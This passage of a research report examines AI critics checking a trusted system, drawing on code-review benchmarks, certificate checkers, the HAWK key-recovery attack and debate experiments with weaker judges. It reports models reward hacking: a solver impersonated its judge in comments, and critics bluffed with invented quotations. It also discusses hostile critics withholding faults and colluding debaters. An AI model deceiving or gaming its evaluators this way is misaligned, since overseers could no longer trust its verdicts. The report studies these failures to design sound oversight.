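*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder task. It gave models 20 whole software projects as they stood at the start of 2025, and compared the models' findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Two models found less than 1 percent of these bugs when they reviewed each project in a single session. Dividing each project into small groups of files raised the share found roughly tenfold, and the best result was 20.8 percent.

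Dividing the work also lowered precision. In the single sessions, 17 percent of one model's findings and 32 percent of the other's matched a bug that the maintainers fixed. With the divided projects, no model exceeded 8.1 percent. Giving a model more time to reason increased recall without reducing precision. GPT-5.6 Luna's recall rose from 5.3 to 17.3 percent while its precision stayed at about 7 percent, but it produced more than three times as many findings for people to check.

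Most of the unmatched findings were real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed. Paina and colleagues had a panel of models try to demonstrate each bug in a sample of findings, and the panel judged about 85 percent of them valid. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93 percent of the findings that both could decide. The share of valid findings was 64 to 73 percent for three of the nine models whose findings were checked, and 89 to 95 percent for the others. This is the most direct evidence here that recent models invent between 5 and 36 percent of the faults they report, depending on the model.

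Other studies use looser measures. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, looked at whether people marked each of 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers as resolved. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports how often the company's engineers marked its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Estimates of the share of findings that are good range from under 10 to over 99 percent, largely because researchers count different things.

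| What counted as a good finding | Source | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers did not mark it incorrect | Anthropic | Over 99% |
| A panel of models judged it valid | Paina and colleagues | About 85% |
| Someone marked the comment as resolved | Cynthia and colleagues | 55 to 73%, depending on the tool |
| The author changed the code | Trębacz and colleagues | 53% |
| Maintainers fixed the same bug within 18 months | Paina and colleagues | At most 8% |

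Anthropic's figure is probably too favourable, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it as wrong. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent after the company adopted the tool, but this counts comments rather than bugs.

Whether developers mark a comment as resolved is also an unreliable sign of its quality. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67, the developers said the AI was wrong, and in 112 they said the code was deliberately written that way. In another 114, they had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. Developers did not reply to most unresolved comments.

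The best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was whether it included a ready-made correction. The critic can't offer corrections in the strict form of the arrangement, so people may act on fewer of its flags. The result also suggests that people would be quick to accept corrections from a hostile critic if it were allowed to make them.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) report worse results from 98 abandoned code changes that only automated tools had reviewed. For 12 of the 13 tools, fewer than 60 percent of comments on average raised an important problem. This is weak evidence about precision, because the researchers identified important problems mainly by searching for keywords, and abandoned changes may not be typical.

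### Is finding faults easier than producing answers?

Many proposals for using AI critics assume that finding a fault in an answer is easier than producing a good answer. Trębacz and colleagues report some support for this. OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation needed to write a code change. The test could not credit the reviewer for any new bugs it found.

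*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models answer questions with how well they criticise answers. Eight models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged 16 to 99 percent of the answers correct, depending on the model, but agreed with 88 to 96 percent of the critiques. It judged only 15.7 percent of answers from the weakest model, GPT-3.5, correct, but agreed with 95.3 percent of that model's critiques.

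This looks like strong evidence that criticism is easier, but it assumes GPT-5.4's judgments are correct. If GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as a critic, the comparison counts the critic's mistake as a success. The wide range in the models' answers is probably real, since GPT-3.5 is clearly much worse at mathematics than the newest models, but the high agreement on critiques is less certain.

The agreement rate can also be high for a critic with no skill, if nearly all the correct verdicts are the same. Marro and colleagues report each critic's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and leaves out cases where the critic and GPT-5.4 agree on a negative verdict. GPT-3.5's F1 score is 0.976, which is what an agreement rate of 0.953 produces when there are no such cases. The other models' scores fit this pattern almost exactly. A critic that gave a positive verdict every time could therefore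 have done at least as well, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-3.5 can tell right answers from wrong ones.

How easily a critic finds faults also depends on how much it has to search. Recent models caught most of the known bugs when they reviewed one code change at a time, but when they reviewed a whole project at once, they caught almost none of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. The two tests used different bugs, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the size of the search probably explains much of the gap. A bank would likely get better results by asking its critic about individual payments than by asking what is wrong with the whole screening program.

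### Shared blind spots

Marro and colleagues also looked for errors that every critic had missed. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism, and judged that the two answers contradicted each other in 4.2 percent of pairs. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong. For any two of the four strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4 percent. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer errors escape as models improve. But strong models might also be making the same errors, in which case their wrong answers would not contradict each other.

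There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if both are generally accurate, come from the same developer or have the same underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

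In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3.

Code reviewers show the same pattern. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. Another model had an 87 percent chance of finding a bug that all nine runs had found, and a 5 percent chance of finding one that all nine had missed.

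Shared blind spots are more of a concern when the trusted system is a small language model, particularly one from the critic's own developer, than when it is a string-matching program, whose mistakes have little to do with how language models work. The difference in ability between the critic and a small model may reduce the overlap in their errors somewhat, since that overlap is strongest between accurate models.

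*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from another source. The average failure rate was 64.5 percent. A critic also avoids this weakness because it reviews another system's work.

Because OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review its code, it also worries that the model could learn to write code that its own reviewer won't flag. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs of this, and so far they think the reviewer remains effective. A fixed trusted system can't learn to do this, but its developers could create the same problem if they kept changing it until the critic stopped flagging faults.

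Running more critics doesn't necessarily catch the faults that one critic misses. If two critics each miss 28 percent of faults, only about 8 percent escape both when their misses are unrelated, but 28 percent still escape when they miss the same faults. Paina and colleagues combined five runs of one model, Muse Spark 1.3, and recall rose from 15.9 to 26.7 percent. Five critics with the same individual recall and unrelated misses would have found about 58 percent of the bugs.

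Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another model. The maintainers' fixes more often involved bugs that appeared only in a particular computing environment, or that people could notice only by looking at the program's output, while the models mostly read the code. A bank could similarly use customer complaints and later investigations to find errors that no critic would see in the payment records.

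## Criticisms that can be checked without trusting the critic

Trębacz sometimes needed an hour to check whether a comment from OpenAI's AI reviewer was right. An adjudicator can avoid most of this work if the critic supplies evidence that a simple program can test. A criticism with such evidence, or *checkable flag*, is as useful from a hostile critic as from a friendly one.

Checkable flags are possible because finding a counterexample can be much harder than checking one. A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old mathematical claim about functions made from polynomials. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* describes it as the claim that if such a function is reversible near every point, it is reversible everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample he had found using the AI model Claude Fable. According to Smithsonian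 Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, it is a three-dimensional function that meets the conjecture's condition but sends several points to the same place, so it is not reversible.

This function is easy to check, and *Jacobian conjecture solution* does so with a short piece of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The entry is dated the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz didn't need to trust Claude Fable or know how it found the function.

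This kind of evidence suits critics because one example is enough to show that a system has a fault, whereas showing that it has none requires ruling out faults on every possible input.

### A worked example

Suppose the trusted system contains a routine that should sort numbers from smallest to largest. The routine goes through the list once and swaps any two neighbours that are in the wrong order. This works for four of the six possible orders of three different numbers, including [3, 1, 2]. The critic flags the routine as faulty and supplies the list [2, 3, 1]. A small trusted program, the checker, then does the following:

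1. It confirms that the critic has sent a list of numbers and nothing else.
2. It runs a copy of the routine on the list in an isolated environment. The routine leaves 2 and 3 alone, swaps 3 and 1, and returns [2, 1, 3].
3. It compares this output with the definition of a sorted list, which must contain the same numbers as the input, with no number larger than the one after it.
4. It finds that 2 comes before 1, so it upholds the flag.

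If a hostile critic sent [3, 1, 2] instead, the routine would correctly return [1, 2, 3] and the checker would reject the flag. Persuasive wording wouldn't help the critic, because the checker doesn't read explanations. The checker also doesn't let the critic supply the right answer. If it did, the critic might send [3, 1, 2] with a false answer and make a correct output look wrong.

The organisation still has to trust the checker, the specification and the isolation. A bug in the checker could make it uphold false flags. The specification defines a correct result, so if it is wrong, the checker will enforce the wrong definition. Isolation prevents the test from changing anything else, which is especially important if the critic sends code. A test input of three numbers can't do much damage, but a test script from a hostile critic could alter the routine being tested before running it, or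 print a false result. Accepting only data is therefore safer where possible.

The organisation doesn't have to trust the critic's motives, its explanation of the fault or the way it found the list.

### Small checkers for untrusted programs

Computer scientists developed these methods mainly to deal with bugs. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes an early version by Blum and Kannan, in which a checker runs after a program and either certifies the program's answer for that input or declares the program buggy. The checker may rerun the program on altered inputs, so checking can take longer than the original computation.

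A *certifying algorithm* produces evidence, called a certificate or witness, that makes each of its answers easier to check. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), a checker receives the input *x*, the output *y* and the witness *w*, and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct output for *x*.

One example is the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others. Given 252 and 198, it returns 18 together with the numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both inputs and that

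4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The checker needs only simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the algorithm found its answer.

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes a software library whose developers adopted this approach in about 1995. One of its programs decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. If it can, the program returns a layout. Otherwise it returns a part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues later suggested that every algorithm should produce certificates, and that each checker should be either very simple or formally verified, meaning proved correct.

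Others applied the idea to untrusted sources. *ProofSketcher* (2026) gives the early example of proof-carrying code, which lets a computer safely accept a program from an untrusted producer if the program comes with a valid proof.

The most developed example involves SAT solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of conditions. Engineers use them to check hardware and software designs. Anyone can check a combination that a solver finds by substituting the values, but an answer that no combination exists can't be checked this way. *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (2017) notes that Lingeling, a leading solver, turned out to have a bug after years of use. Since 2013, the main tracks of the SAT competitions have required solvers to produce certificates for such answers.

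*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced a certificate format called LRAT. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates it with four conditions on two values, *x* and *y*:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

The first step of the certificate uses conditions 1 and 2 to show that *x* must be true. If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false. The second step uses conditions 3 and 4, which require opposite values of *y* when *x* is true, so no values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four conditions. Because the certificate lists which conditions to use at each step, the checker doesn't have to search for them, which makes the checker simple enough to verify formally.

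The method also works on a large scale. *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves a theorem about patterns in any set of 30 points, sent a solver's proof to a verified checker while the solver was still running, which added little delay. Philipp's tests included certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes, which no person could read.

Philipp used the same approach to control AI agents. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a person reviewed only the specifications. A solver's answer counted only if a verified checker accepted its certificate. The checkers approved all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 17 example programs and the three main checkers.

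Philipp also found faults in three existing proof checkers. One of them, lrat-check, accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem had no solution, even though the proof contained no reasoning. A hostile critic could exploit a fault like this, so a checker isn't trustworthy just because it is small. Philipp had the agents write two separate checkers for almost every certificate format, so that a false certificate would have to pass both.

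### From proofs to bare arguments

The strongest evidence a critic can offer is a machine-checked proof that the system lacks a property it should have. A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. For example, a critic might prove that the bank's program will release every payment to a party whose name is written in a particular script, whatever the payment's other details. To check the proof, the bank needs both the program and the required property in a form that a proof checker can read.

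An input that makes a program fail is almost as strong and usually easier to produce, though it demonstrates only one failure. The checker must also be able to reproduce the failure, which is simple for a string-matching program. A small language model may give different answers to the same input, so the bank might have to run the test several times and decide how many failures are too many.

A critic can also point to two outputs that contradict each other. Suppose the program released one payment and held another that was identical in every relevant way. The checker can confirm this without knowing which decision was right. At least one decision must be wrong, but a hostile critic might raise the contradiction hoping that the bank will reverse the correct one.

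A citation is weaker still. If the critic claims that a customer is on a sanctions list and gives the entry number, the adjudicator can look up the entry but still has to judge whether it refers to that customer. The quotation check used by Handschuh and colleagues has the same weakness. A citation is much stronger if a program can make the comparison, for example by checking that the passport number in the payment record matches the one on the list.

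The weakest flag is a bare argument, which the adjudicator can assess only by following the reasoning. One example concerns HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a June 2026 paper arguing that an attacker could efficiently recover HAWK's secret keys if four assumptions held. The June paper's authors called the assumptions very plausible, but had not tested them and did not claim to have broken HAWK.

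Saarinen spent two days implementing the attack with the help of AI models. At a very small size, 17 of 2,467 trials succeeded. At twice that size, none of 51 did, but this is weak evidence because the earlier success rate would have produced less than one success on average. Stronger evidence came from a quantity related to the number of attempts needed, which grew about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. The paper's estimate implied that the number of attempts would grow only about eightfold when the size doubled. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions, and Cong Ling, one of the paper's authors, later acknowledged that the assumption was invalid.

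### The HAWK case

A month later, a different attack on HAWK came with a program that anyone could run. By then, HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. A researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography worked with the model, mostly giving project management advice.

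HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown earlier that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the key much easier to recover, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK. Claude found one, and a person reached similar results later the same week. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Van Gent says only one modest step had been missing.

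Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, report testing the attack on two public keys that they generated with HAWK's official software. The keys were for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target for attackers. Their program recovered a working secret key for each within a few hours on a single server. It then used the recovered keys to sign messages, and the official software accepted the signatures.

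This test resembles the sorting example. The official software is the checker, so whoever runs the test doesn't have to trust Claude or understand the mathematics. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released program can also attack newly generated keys, so a sceptic can rule out that Anthropic prepared the answers in advance.

The test covers only the smallest version. For the two versions intended for real use, the attack is faster than earlier ones but far too slow to run. Straznickas and Weis estimate that it reduces the work from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> operations for HAWK-512, and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup> for HAWK-1024. These figures depend on a mathematical proof and a model of the computing resources required. A script confirmed several of the proof's main steps on small examples, and HAWK's designers reviewed the work. Experts therefore still had to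 judge the part of the criticism that mattered most for the standard.

Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28. According to The Hacker News, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest calculation needed to recover a key. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that HAWK was less secure than hoped but not completely broken.

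Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. This attack needs about 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages, so nobody can run it in full. Claude developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic says the HAWK attack was much easier to verify because it runs from beginning to end.

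When a full demonstration is impractical, an organisation can ask the critic to show the fault on a smaller version of the system. Someone must then judge whether the result carries over to the full version. A working demonstration can also help an attacker. HAWK was not in use, but a list of names that reliably get past a bank's screening program would help people evade sanctions, so the bank would have to keep it secret.

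### When the specification is wrong

A valid counterexample shows only that the system and the specification disagree. Suppose the specification for the sorting routine mistakenly requires each number to be smaller than the next, which rules out repeated numbers. A hostile critic submits [2, 1, 2] as a counterexample. The routine correctly returns [1, 2, 2], but the checker accepts the criticism because the second 2 is not larger than the first. If the numbers are a bank's payments and a programmer responds by making the routine remove duplicates, the bank loses a payment.

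The earlier bound on harm still applies, but *V* is now the number of correct decisions that the specification wrongly rejects, rather than the number that the critic can persuade the adjudicator to abandon. *V* could be zero, but it could also be large, because a program will repeat the same mistake every time the critic exploits it.

A specification can also be too loose. If it requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass, and the checker will reject correct flags that numbers are missing.

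Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the published standard for SMT-LIB, a language for describing problems to solvers. Another definition in the standard, read literally, gave different results from a leading solver on 12,867 inputs. A specification in Philipp's own project failed four of its six independent reviews, although the project's automated validator had reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer got the system to certify a false result by exploiting two components that interpreted the same symbol differently.

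Evidence can also be valid but apply to the wrong problem. Philipp describes a solver called Sundance that ignored commands to withdraw earlier conditions, so it proved a problem unsolvable because of conditions that were no longer part of it. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was correct for the problem Sundance had actually solved. A critic could similarly send the bank a real failure from an old version of its program. To prevent this, the checker should load the current version itself rather than accept a copy or description from the critic.

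Philipp's system blocks AI agents from changing a specification after reviewers have approved it, but this can preserve a mistake in the specification. No tool can establish that a specification matches what people intended. The bank should therefore keep the critic from writing or changing the specification, and have a person decide whether an upheld flag is due to a fault in the program or in the specification.

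### Faults without a short proof

Many faults don't have a short proof. Some depend on facts missing from the bank's records, and whether a policy is unfair depends partly on values. A critic can still make part of such a complaint checkable, for instance by finding two customers who differ only in nationality and received different decisions. A program can confirm this, but people have to decide whether the different treatment is justified.

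The bank could act only on checkable flags. Suppose 30 of the well-meaning critic's 80 true flags can carry conclusive evidence, such as a matching passport number, and the bank ignores the rest. It then ends the day with 70 errors if the critic means well and 100 if it is hostile, assuming that the specification is right and the critic can't alter the records. With a cap of 278 flags and a human adjudicator, the figures were 48 and, at worst, 378. Acting only on checkable flags leaves fewer errors on average if the chance of hostility is above about 7 percent.

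This policy does not address withheld faults, because no certificate can show that a critic has reported everything it found. A proof that the sorting routine works on every list would rule out sorting errors, but the routine could still be too slow or leak private data. Dao (2026) showed in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* that HAWK lacked some additional security properties claimed in its specification, partly because its official software made almost no checks on the public keys it received. Someone could confirm every step of Claude's attack without learning about this other fault.

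## Settling disagreements with a weaker model as judge

Many flags will come with an argument instead of a test or a proof, and someone has to weigh it. Staff would need 46 hours a day to weigh the well-meaning critic's 278 flags, so the bank might give the job to a language model it already trusts. This model would be weaker than the critic and would have to judge arguments it may not fully follow.

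### The procedure and its default rules

The trusted system gives its answer and the critic objects. The trusted side may then reply. The adjudicator, which debate researchers call the judge, upholds the flag, rejects it or reports that it can't decide. For undecided flags, the bank can keep the program's decision, hold the payment or pass the case to a person.

Suppose a well-meaning critic objects to 278 payments that the program released. The judge can't decide 100 of these flags, and 30 of those are right. If the bank keeps the program's decisions, it releases 30 payments it should have stopped. If it holds all 100, it stops those 30 but delays 70 legitimate payments. Holding is better if a wrong release costs the bank more than about 2.3 times as much as a wrong delay. The bank could have people review the 100 flags instead, but that would take about 17 hours of work a day, and people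 make mistakes too.

A hostile critic could write 278 flags that are too confusing for the judge to decide. Sending them all to staff might take time away from more important cases, and holding them all would delay 278 legitimate payments. The bank could limit the damage by holding at most, say, 20 undecided payments a day and keeping the program's decision on the rest.

If the critic objects to a hold rather than a release, keeping the trusted system's decision means holding the payment. An innocent customer's payment then stays blocked if the judge can't settle the objection.

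The bank also needs a way to tell when the judge is undecided. It could ask the judge the same question eight times and treat a close vote as undecided. But no default rule helps when a false argument convinces the judge every time.

### Where debate worked and where it didn't

Irving and colleagues proposed debates in which two equally strong models, trained by playing against each other, narrow their dispute until it reaches a claim that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented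 one. The judge then only has to look up which version is in use.

Irving and colleagues also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle questions it would need far more computation to answer alone. Real models don't play perfectly, so other researchers tested the idea.

In many early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a story, and the judge answered questions about it without seeing it. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Part of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

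*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge could see everything, and the results were weaker. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat a judge working alone. Debate did offer some protection compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and nobody replies. Weak judges did slightly better in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had picked the right answer, but much worse when it had picked the wrong one. The bank's judge can read the same payment record as the critic, so its position is closer to the tasks where the judge could see everything.

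### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, examines when debate helps. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer, but not the hidden tests or grid used to check the answer.

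A strong model wrote each answer. In the proposer-critic debate, the same model, acting as critic, read the answer, decided whether it agreed and explained why. The proposer and critic then gave two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model ruled on the answer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither setup required the model to defend a view it judged to be wrong.

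The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is based on the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

They calculated macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for right answers and one for wrong answers. Suppose 60.8 percent of the answers are right and a judge approves every answer. Its accuracy is 60.8 percent, which looks respectable, but it never catches a wrong answer. Its F1 score is therefore 0.756 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

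The table shows each judge's macro-F1. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself in a reviewed set of transcripts where its verdict was right.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% → 100% |
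| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% → 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three pairings, although the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Debate made no detectable difference on the other two pairings, but the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected about as many right ones.

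A commenter on the researchers' later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), objected that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. The researchers responded with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Debate still gained 13 to 14 points by that measure on the same three pairings, so the choice of score doesn't explain the result.

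Consultancy can also be a misleading baseline, because hearing only one side can make a judge worse. When the researchers added mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.682 in consultancy, 0.746 in debate and 0.750 when it saw only the answer. In that case, debate beat consultancy but did not improve on showing the judge only the answer. On the three successful pairings in the table, however, judges scored 15 to 19 points higher in debate than when they saw only the answer.

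### The two conditions

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

On the three successful pairings, the critic had a clearly higher macro-F1 than the judge did when shown only the answer, and with the critic's help the judge came within 3 points of the critic's score. On the two failing pairings, the critic and judge scored about the same, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic. The strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them on all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so this alone wasn't enough for debate to succeed.

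The last column of the table shows the difference in checking. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82 percent of its right verdicts without a critic, but in only 31 percent with one. When it saw only the answer and the critic's first statement, the share was 16 percent. It reported the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. Both conditions failed together on both pairings, so the study can't show how much each one matters. The rule also rests on only five pairings, which makes it more a well-supported hypothesis than a law.

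Even the judges that benefited may have relied too much on the critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers think the judge was probably accepting the critic's view without scrutiny, despite instructions to examine both sides. The review that found this judge checking 98 percent of the time covered only correct verdicts, so it would have missed cases where the judge adopted the critic's error.

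The critics' mistakes were mostly missed wrong answers rather than invented objections. So the fall in recall is better evidence that judges follow a critic's mistaken approval than that they would uphold a false flag. At the bank, however, a critic that stays silent isn't approving the payment, and the judge never sees it.

### Why one criticism was enough

Leaving out the later speeches made no measurable difference. On the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether they read the whole exchange or only the answer and the critic's first statement. A judge willing to check an objection can usually do so as soon as the critic raises it. If the critic knows no more than the judge, or the judge won't check, further speeches don't help either.

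Adding a second independent consultant to argue for the answer was not a substitute for criticism. On the programming problems, it made no significant difference to the larger Qwen pairing's score and lowered the smaller pairing's by 5.6 points.

The judges' instructions for the programming problems also included a default rule, to "lean toward correct when in doubt", and told the judge to demand a concrete failing input before calling an answer wrong. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing still rejected some answers that both debaters supported. In a sample of these cases, it tended to invent its own counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. Removing these instructions and two related ones raised its consultancy score by about 8 points and barely changed its debate score. A bank would do better to apply its default rule in ordinary software, by counting votes, than to rely on the judge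 to follow it.

### When the defender is weaker than the critic

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one strong model both wrote the answers and criticised them, so the defender was as capable as the critic. The critic was also free to agree. At the bank, the defender is weaker than the critic. A string-matching program can't reply at all, and a small language model may miss the flaw in a skilful objection. A false objection that an equally capable defender would expose can therefore go unanswered, and the bank then reverses a correct decision. The finding that rebuttals add nothing is not very reassuring here, because it comes from critics that weren't trying to mislead anyone.

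Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied critics with a reason to mislead. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell as it learned to fool the judge, for example by writing comments that impersonated the judge. The researchers then had the same model play a critic as well, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near its peak for much longer.

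The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but training taught them to attack almost everything instead. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, the critic turned to bluffing. It easily swayed the judge by inventing quotations, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem and putting its claims in capitals.

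In this case, letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge's verdicts more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and no reply. Early trials with the normal judge found no benefit from replies. So a reply seems to matter most when the judge is weak and the critic is dishonest, which is the case the bank has to plan for.

The solver could also improve while the judge made many mistakes. When Kenton and colleagues told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors that the judge believed, yet the solver's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Training can tolerate bad verdicts because it draws on a very large number of verdicts. At the bank, however, every false flag that the judge upholds is an error for a real customer.

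Evenly matched debaters don't guarantee a good verdict either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about lesser-known science and technology, with one always assigned the false side. GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge rose from 85 percent before the debates to 90 percent after. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. In most settings, the model judges showed no improvement comparable to that of the human judges.

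### Experiments with unequal debaters

The closest experiments made the two sides unequal in effort or training rather than in underlying ability. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group, generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. This let the researchers simulate a proposer or a critic that chose the most persuasive of several attempts, and vary the number of attempts separately for each side.

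On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the critic pick its most damaging critique out of ten did not detectably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Replies helped on programming and logic problems but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Generating the arguments cost about $500 a question, and the main analysis covered only 28 questions, so small effects would have been hard to detect. The test measured whether good solutions did better than bad ones, but not how often a hostile critic could get a good one rejected.

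Kenton and colleagues compared solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Early in training, a critic with more training beat the same solver more often than a critic with less. This shows that a more skilled critic wins more arguments, but not how many of the extra wins were deserved. Neither experiment set a strong critic against a much weaker defender, so the bank's case remains largely untested.

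### Giving the trusted side a better defence

The bank could let a second copy of the strong model defend the program's decisions. This copy would be as capable as the critic, but the bank has no more reason to trust it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. A hostile defender could deliberately argue badly, which might convince the judge that the critic is right.

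One safeguard is to have the judge rule first without the defender, and to show it the defence only if it upholds the flag. The judge may then reverse its ruling, but a bad defence can't cause it to uphold a flag it would otherwise have rejected. A defender working with a hostile critic would therefore be useless, but it could not add errors.

Even an honest defender does some harm if it is told to defend every decision, because it will also argue skilfully for the wrong ones. With the well-meaning critic from the earlier example, the judge upholds 72 true flags and about 20 false ones. If the defender overturned 15 of the false flags and 10 of the true ones, the bank would end the day with 43 errors instead of 48. If it overturned the same 15 false flags but 20 true ones, the bank would end with 53. Letting the defender concede when it agrees with the critic would preserve more of the true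 flags.

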